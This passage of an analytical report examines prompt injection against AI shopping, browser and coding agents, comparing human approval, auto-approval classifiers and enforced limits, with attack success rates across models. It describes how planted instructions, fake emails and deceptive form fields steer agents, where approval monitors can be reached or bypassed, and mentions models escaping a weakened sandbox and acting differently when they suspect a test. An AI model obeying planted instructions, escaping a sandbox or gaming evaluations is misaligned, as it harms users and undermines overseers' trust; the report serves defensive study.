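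An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. If this result from a small sample holds up, a warning about one bad review would do little to make the user more careful about their next purchase.

### Fewer prompts, but more approvals

If too many prompts cause the trouble, letting users set rules in advance should help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

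| Who decided | People | Average number of prompts | Out-of-scope actions approved when asked | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| A model for eight actions, the user for the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

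The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, yet they approved far more of the actions they should have refused. They could have chosen "never", but chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected already, though the study can't confirm that. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may differ in other ways.

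Yan's result weakens the simplest argument against frequent prompts. But 18 actions may be too few for a habit to form, and more than a third of them were out of scope, a much larger share than a user would normally see.

### Habit

Three older security studies cited by Hossain and colleagues show that clicking through prompts without reading them is common but not inevitable. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found in a field experiment that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few Android users paid attention to the permissions an app requested or understood them. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found in a large-scale study of browser security warnings that the warnings' effect depended strongly on their design.

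The largest recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from an earlier published figure of 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read plans more closely than permission prompts, although they may just disagree about how to do the work. In Claude's browser extension, the older side panel shows users a plan before Claude starts, including the sites it will visit, but the newer panel doesn't.

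Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shopper using her own card. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it was about to make automatic approval the default. Even so, the gap between this experiment's result and the others is large. People refused 45% to 76% of harmful requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where half the requests were harmful, and about 60% in Yan's study when they were asked to approve every action. In Anthropic's experiment,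 testers saw one dangerous request among many harmless ones, which is closer to how a user would encounter a planted instruction.

These rates affect whether an assistant should ask at all. In the earlier example of a £500 loss, asking was never the best choice if the user caught fewer than about 10% of bad requests. A rate of 13.6% is barely above that threshold, and 5% is well below it.

The stricter the rule, the sooner a user reaches 50 prompts. Undisturbed runs in the WebTrap tests averaged 9.9 steps, so a user who had to approve every step would reach 50 prompts in about five tasks. At SPIDES's average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, she would reach 50 in about 27 tasks. Anthropic measured the decline within single sessions, so prompts spread over several weeks may do less harm.

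### Letting a model approve

Automatic approval replaces most prompts with a second model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this works for coding:

1. A scanner checks files, web pages and other results for planted instructions, and adds a warning if it finds any.
2. Fixed rules let routine actions through, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
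3. For anything else, a model gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
4. If it blocks the action, the model reconsiders with more careful reasoning.
5. If the action stays blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to asking the user.

The approving model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or anything else Claude has read. Planted text therefore can't reach it directly, and Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. Chrome's User Alignment Critic uses a similar separation.

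Anthropic has published several error rates for this system:

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 actions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 52 actions | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send private data out | 1,000 actions | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the testers | 1,053 commands | Missed 11%, compared with 86.4% for people |
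| Invented attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | Not published | Missed 12% before improvements and 7% after |

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 real cases, the model recognised the danger but read too much into something the user had said. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the code's history. A shopping assistant could make the same mistake by cancelling an order when the user had asked it to "sort out my earbuds order".

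Ambiguity can raise the error rate much further. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which the system missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the missed actions were file edits that the fixed rules allow without sending them to the model. Because the scenarios were meant to be hard, 81% is not an estimate of the error rate in everyday work, but the test shows that the error rate depends heavily on which actions the rules send to the model for review.

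Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions, with 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with automatic approval on. But only 0.09% succeeded when nothing checked the actions, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent system for its coding assistant, Codex. That system cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83% of attempts. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, not against either approval system.

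None of these figures measures the version in Claude's browser extension, which differs in that its automatic check can see the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*. The screenshot should help the check work out what a click will do, but it also means that a hostile review on the screen can reach the model that is supposed to stop the assistant from obeying it.

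### Which decisions to leave to the user

Tang and colleagues argue that people should keep control of high-stakes actions, such as disclosing personal data or accepting legal terms, because human judgement is the last safeguard against a manipulative page. Anthropic partly agrees, and suggests in its browser guide that users consider manual approval for work involving money, messages sent in their name or important files.

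The case against relying on people starts with approval fatigue. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both call it a core weakness. Michael and Roesner accept that constant prompts wear users down, but they also object to model reviewers, because users can't see or control how the models decide. They favour fixed rules that ordinary software enforces. Hossain and colleagues would have software settle the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to the user, with any gaps in the evidence marked.

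Anthropic's experiment gives some support to that division. Automatic approval let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Prompting people to confirm every action the model has approved would therefore catch about 5% of its misses.

Asking the user only about the actions the model blocks looks more promising. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the model misses 17% of those and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about eight dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. The user would answer about 48 questions instead of 10,000, and about one in six would concern a dangerous action. People might well read these questions more carefully, though none of these experiments tested this.

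About two dangerous actions would still go ahead without her seeing them. A fixed rule can cover the worst of these by requiring the assistant to ask before it pays, posts in public or sends private data to someone new, regardless of the model's output. For the earbuds, the assistant could ask just once, at the payment step. If it also mentions the £60 pair then, she is more likely to notice if a false review swayed the choice.

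## How well deployed assistants resist attack

A user who answers fewer prompts depends more on the assistant's resistance to planted instructions. Anthropic publishes the most detailed measurements of this for browser use, and in its latest tests almost no attack succeeded with all safeguards on. How reassuring that is depends on who wrote the attacks, how often they tried and which safeguards were running, all of which changed between tests.

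### Anthropic's browser results

In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers an early version of its Chrome extension. In Anthropic's own tests, planted instructions had succeeded 23.6% of the time before the company added new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. Willison called the 11.2% rate "catastrophic". Jeffrey's *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* describes a case in which a fake email from an employer got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking.

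By November 2025, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards was 1.4%. The attacker in that test was a program that tried and combined many techniques Anthropic already knew to be effective.

The older attacks almost never succeeded against later models, so they could no longer be used to measure progress. For Opus 4.8, in May 2026, Anthropic had professional attackers find new ones in more complex web environments. This produced 129 scenarios, each attempted ten times, with a program in each to check whether the attack had worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the same scenarios. Anthropic then switched to a set of 110 for Fable 5.1. The table gives results with the models' extended reasoning turned on.

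| Model | Scenarios | No safeguards: attempts that succeeded | No safeguards: scenarios with a success | With safeguards: attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, first report | 129 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8, second report | 129 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% (auto mode) |
| Mythos 5 | 129 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% (auto mode) |
| Opus 5 | 129 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% (auto mode) |
| Sonnet 5 | 129 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% (auto mode) |
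| Fable 5 | 110 | 6.04% | 18 | 0.09% (auto mode) |
| Fable 5.1 | 110 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% (auto mode) |
| Opus 5 | 110 | 2.09% | 7 | 0% (auto mode) |
| Sonnet 5 | 110 | 0.28% | 2 | 0% (auto mode) |

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automatic approval system. Its detectors scan what the model reads, and its classifier blocks dangerous actions. Opus 4.8's result improved from 0.5% to 0.08% between the two reports because the safeguards changed, not the model.

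Opus 4.5 scored 1.4% with safeguards on an older test. On a newer test with harder attacks, Opus 4.8 scored 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The rise from 1.4% to 31.5% therefore doesn't mean that Claude became easier to attack. The two scores with safeguards can't be compared directly either, because the attacks were different.

Newer models weren't always more resistant. Mythos 5 failed in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards, while the earlier Mythos Preview failed in 5.9%. Extended reasoning didn't reliably help either. Opus 4.8 failed in 31.5% of attempts with it and 17.8% without it.

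These results have two limits. First, the attackers developed their attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran the same attacks on the other models without anyone revising them against Opus 5 or auto mode. Second, Anthropic ran the later tests in Claude Cowork, another product that can control Chrome, so a user who picks "Skip all approvals" in the browser extension shouldn't expect the rates in the last column.

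### When a weaker model takes over

The assistant may not always run the model the user chose. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1 as risky cybersecurity or biology work, an older model answers instead. In Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1, the session switched to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts and to Opus 5 in 5%. These sessions accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks, and 20 of the 21 were against Opus 4.8.

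From these figures, attacks succeeded in roughly 17% of attempts that switched to Opus 4.8 and about 0.9% of those that stayed with Fable 5.1. The one attack that got past auto mode in that test, against Fable 5, also came after a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and says all were in low-severity scenarios.

An ordinary purchase of earbuds is unlikely to trigger a cybersecurity classifier, but a planted instruction that reads like an attempt to break into something might. The instruction would then have an easier target. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

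Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, should switch models less often. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it had about 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, though Opus 4.8 still answers the cybersecurity ones. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test would look safer in test results than it is on a real shop's page.

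The same report also compares how often Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 overstep their limits by themselves. Anthropic put the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Opus 5.5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These figures don't show how well a model resists a hostile review.

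### The Gray Swan benchmark

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to plant instructions that make AI agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unwanted payment. Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AI developers to build a benchmark from the attacks that succeeded against several models. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

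Anthropic first reported a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, then one with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table gives the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts. The first figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder.

| Model | First version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
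| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |

In the first version of the test, attackers given one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In the larger version, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time against most models from companies other than Anthropic. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to planted instructions and the other models through their public services, which may have had such safeguards, so the comparison is probably fair to Anthropic's competitors.

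Opus 5's rate more than doubled between versions, mostly because the test changed. A figure like 2.0% depends on the attacks tested as well as the model.

The benchmark is also a poor guide to browsing. It covers programming, the use of software tools and the control of a desktop through its screen, but has no separate browser category. Mythos 5 did well on it but badly in Anthropic's browser scenarios. Sonnet 5 had a worse Gray Swan score than Opus 4.8 but the best browser result of any model in either set. For Fable 5.1, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts was 4.1% when the model worked through the screen and zero when it used software tools. An assistant that clicks through an online shop is closer to the screen case.

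### What the other companies publish

VentureBeat observed in early 2026 that Anthropic reported attack success rates for Opus 4.6 separately for programming and for work in a graphical interface, for single and repeated attempts, and with and without safeguards. Results for programming and graphical interfaces differed so much that an average would have misrepresented both. In a restricted programming environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

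*OpenAI system card*, a summary by the browser company Tabbit of the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that the model scored 1.000 for resisting instructions planted in connected apps and 0.910 for resisting those in search results and tool calls. The perfect score probably means that the test had become too easy, since attackers in the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the same model 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

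The summary also gives scores for asking the user to confirm actions on a computer: 0.98 for financial actions, 0.99 for other high-risk ones and 0.93 for general ones. If each score is the share of cases the model handled correctly, it got about one in 50 financial actions wrong.

Google and Perplexity's published tests cover individual models and page classifiers. None of them gives an attack success rate for Comet or Gemini in Chrome as customers use them, with every layer of defense running.

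### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI has published more about how it looks for attacks. In its December 2025 account of hardening Atlas, it described an attacker that it trained by reinforcement learning, which means that the attacker tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The process works in these steps:

1. The attacker, itself a language model, writes a planted instruction aimed at a harmful goal.
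2. A simulator shows what the browser assistant would do on encountering it, and returns the assistant's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker studies this record, revises the instruction and tries again, several times if necessary.
4. It submits a final attack and receives a reward if the attack succeeds.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the assistant's model on the successful attacks and uses the records to improve its other safeguards.

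Rewarding the attacker only for the final result lets it learn long attacks in which no single step achieves much. In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the assistant to write an out-of-office reply, it found the email and sent the user's resignation to their boss instead. After the update, the assistant recognised the email as an attack and told the user.

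OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders when searching for attacks, because it can read the assistant's full reasoning and they can't. It can also use more computing power for the search than most criminals can. The GPT-Red system later extended this approach by training attackers and defenders together.

The method finds weaknesses but can't show that none are left. An attacker trained in a simulator gets better at what the simulator contains, and may never try a kind of page that the simulator's designers didn't think of. OpenAI's account didn't include attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

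### Telling resistance from incompetence

An assistant that can't find the checkout button will never make an unauthorised purchase. Most attack tests would count that as a success for the defence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, built a test called WebTrap Farm to separate the two. (It has no connection to the WebTrap attack.)

Each attack task has a harmless partner that requires the same kind of interaction. If an attack tries to make the assistant download a file, the partner removes the hostile content and simply asks it to click the download button. When the assistant takes the harmful action, the attack has succeeded. When it doesn't, the partner task decides what that means. If the assistant completes the partner, the researchers credit it with a defence. If it fails the partner too, they leave the task out. So

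attack success rate = attacks that succeeded / (attacks that succeeded + attacks defended).

Excluding tasks that an assistant is too weak to attempt can raise its measured attack success rate substantially. For the open-source assistant Agent-E, the researchers kept 61.33% of tasks after this exclusion, and attacks succeeded on 20.24% of those. Counting every task would have given about 12%. For Skyvern 2.0, a more capable assistant, the exclusion raises the rate only from about 36% to 42%.

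Wu and colleagues tested six versions of four open-source assistants, each with seven models, and two commercial systems with their own models. In 160 of the 505 attack tasks, the user makes a harmful request, which doesn't endanger her. The other 345 use planted instructions or deceptive page design.

| Assistant | Planted instructions | Deceptive design | All attacks, including harmful requests |
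|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.4% | 54.4% | 42.3% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| Browser Use, screenshots | 40.6% | 36.2% | 34.1% |
| Browser Use, text | 35.4% | 37.1% | 33.8% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0% | 24.0% | 21.8% |
| Agent-E | 25.2% | 23.0% | 20.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.7% | 22.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14.3% | 25.5% | 15.1% |

The overall rate for the open-source assistants was 32.55%. The commercial systems did better, which Wu and colleagues attribute to stronger safeguards. They may be right, but each commercial system ran on only one model, so the test can't separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model. Claude Computer Use ran on Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's results of zero for newer models with auto mode.

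Some of the attacks contained no hostile text. The researchers added an unnecessary field, such as one for a credit card number, to an ordinary form without explaining it. In the planted-instruction set, SeeAct still took the harmful action in 50.0% of these cases, compared with 49.4% when the page also included persuasive text. Obvious attack phrases sometimes made the model more cautious, whereas it treated an unexplained card field like any other field to fill in. A detector that scans for hostile instructions would flag nothing on such a page, but a check on the proposed action could still flag a card number as unnecessary for a course registration.

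### Which parts of the harness helped

The harness made a big difference even with the same model. With GPT-4o, Agent-E defended against 83.8% of the attacks it was capable of carrying out, and Skyvern 2.0 against 42.9%. To find out why, Wu and colleagues traced where each attack stopped, then changed one part of the harness at a time and reran 100 tasks with hostile pages. For each stage, the table gives the share of still-active attacks that stopped there. The case counts are the smallest that fit the published percentages.

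| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-E sees every page element instead of a filtered selection | 56.9% (41 of 72) | 50.7% (36 of 71) |
| Skyvern 1.0's planner loses the instruction to keep to the user's goal | 70.7% (29 of 41) | 54.1% (20 of 37) |
| Agent-E's planner also receives the user's original request | 19.4% (6 of 31) | 43.6% (17 of 39) |

Agent-E divides the work between several model calls, and its planner normally receives only a summary written by an earlier call. A planted instruction could enter that summary as a step in the plan, and the planner then treated it as legitimate. Giving the planner the user's own words let it detect the mismatch between the instruction and the request. This is the best supported of the three results and takes almost no effort to apply. The effect of filtering is small enough that it could be due to chance.

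The last stage, when the harness turns a decision into a click, stopped hardly any attacks. Wu and colleagues conclude that checks at that stage should only be a fallback, since each click looks harmless by then. But the harnesses they tested had no real checks there. Either software translated the model's choice into a browser command, or a second model did so and occasionally refused. The result doesn't apply to designs such as SPIDES, which check the source of the data behind each click.

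A model's resistance can weaken within a task. Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application that also asked for a credit card number, and its prompt included a warning against giving out sensitive information. It refused at first to enter the number, but it failed to detect that it had already submitted the form and kept starting again. Over repeated attempts, its reasoning described the field first as unsafe, then as irrelevant, and finally as required, and it entered the number even though the warning was still in the prompt. A retry limit enforced by the harness would have ended the task before then.

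### What the attack rate leaves out

A low attack rate also doesn't show whether an assistant can still do ordinary tasks. *AgentDyn*, a benchmark from February 2026, includes tasks in which an AI agent must follow helpful instructions from third parties, as a shopping assistant does at a checkout. A defence that rejects all such instructions will fail these tasks. Nearly all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

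With Opus 4.8, Anthropic openly accepted a higher attack success rate in exchange for a model that less often mistook harmless content for an attack. In programming tasks with safeguards on, attacks succeeded in 2.09% of attempts, up from 0.43% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's browser results give attack success rates but not task completion rates, so they don't show how many purchases auto mode would interrupt to achieve an attack success rate of zero.

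Mistakes in a test can affect the measured success rate of attacks as much as the defence does. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled as having the model's reasoning turned off had left it on. In the first report, attacks on Opus 5 in desktop tasks without reasoning succeeded in 0.39% of attempts, compared with 3.57% in a corrected rerun that also allowed switches to older models.

### How to read a rate of zero

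When no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate p could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For the 129 scenarios in Opus 5's test, this gives about 2.3%. For the 110 in Fable 5.1's, it gives 2.7%.

Attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, so the ten attempts Anthropic made at each one don't justify using n = 1,290, which would lower the limit to 0.23%. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random, about 40 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one. Only 11 did, and in those 11 more than 40% of attempts succeeded. A model tends to have a few serious weaknesses rather than a small, even chance of failing anywhere. The number of different scenarios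 is therefore a better measure of how well a test covers the possibilities than the number of attempts.

The same caution applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ,

which is about 63% for 100 attempts. When the weaknesses are concentrated, repeating an attack that fails gains the attacker less than this, and repeating one that works gains much more. Someone who finds a hostile review that fools an assistant four times in ten can post it on every shop that sells earbuds.

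An attacker also doesn't have to succeed against any particular person. A review with a 0.27% chance of working would succeed about 27 times if 10,000 assistants read it.

None of these formulas covers attacks unlike those in the test. The upper limit of 2.3% holds only if future attacks come from the same mix as the 129 scenarios, and an attacker who studies auto mode has good reason to try other kinds.

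### Robust models or enforced limits

Some people think the latest results show that the problem of planted instructions is nearly solved. The Decoder wrote that Opus 5 may have solved it in the browser. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who said that the attack success rate "drops to ~0" when a robust model, detectors and auto mode are used together. The security writer Bruce Schneier claimed less about the same figures in his post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

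For an ordinary shopper, there is a good argument for the optimistic view. Suppose her assistant reads 20 pages to choose earbuds, 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, and attacks succeed 2.3% of the time, the highest rate consistent with the Opus 5 test. Her chance of falling victim is about 1 in 22,000. With £500 at stake, her expected loss is about 2p, so answering a question on every purchase, at 50p each in the earlier example, would cost her far more than the attacks.

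The risk rises to the full 2.3% on a page that someone has chosen to attack, such as a popular product's page where every assistant that opens it reads a hostile review. At that risk, if the user catches every bad request, the earlier rule would have the assistant ask her. If she catches only half, the rule would have it stop. The harness can't detect whether it is on such a page, because the attacker chooses which pages to attack.

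The strongest evidence against relying on the measured rates comes from programming tests. Gray Swan's usual automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 across 40 programming scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model, and at least once in every scenario. With the same Anthropic detectors on, the rate rose from 0.39% to 18.21%. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked a dozen published defences.

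Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic because that attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up. This objection is fair for a company's private systems, but weaker for a public shop and a product anyone can subscribe to.

The results for Fable 5.1 partly support the optimists. All of the stronger attacker's successes against it came after the cybersecurity classifier had switched the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. None came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those may have been the easier attacks to resist, since the classifier had sent nearly two-thirds of the requests to Opus 4.8, but the result is still evidence that the newest models are much harder to fool. That isn't enough to protect users, because their safety in these tests depended on which model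 answered.

A limit enforced by ordinary software doesn't depend on the model in this way. If the harness blocks spending above £80 and access to the user's email, those limits hold whether Fable 5.1 or Opus 4.8 is answering, and whatever new wording an attacker finds. SPIDES used such limits to stop every planted instruction in the MicroNet tests. Its guarantee also has conditions, since it needs correct labels and a careful user. But people can check a label or a spending cap before an attack, while they can't check how a model will respond to a sentence an attacker hasn't written yet.

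Auto mode's 0% attack success rates don't really favor either side. Without auto mode, 2% to 4% of attack attempts against Opus 5 still succeeded, so the model alone did not solve the problem. One of auto mode's two layers restricts actions, as the advocates of enforced limits recommend, but a model decides which actions to restrict, and it can be wrong. Enforced limits and robust models also fail on different attacks, which is a practical reason to combine them. A spending cap won't stop the assistant from posting the user's address in a reply, but a robust model would probably refuse to do that. A false review may still lead a robust model to buy the wrong earbuds, in which case the cap limits the loss.
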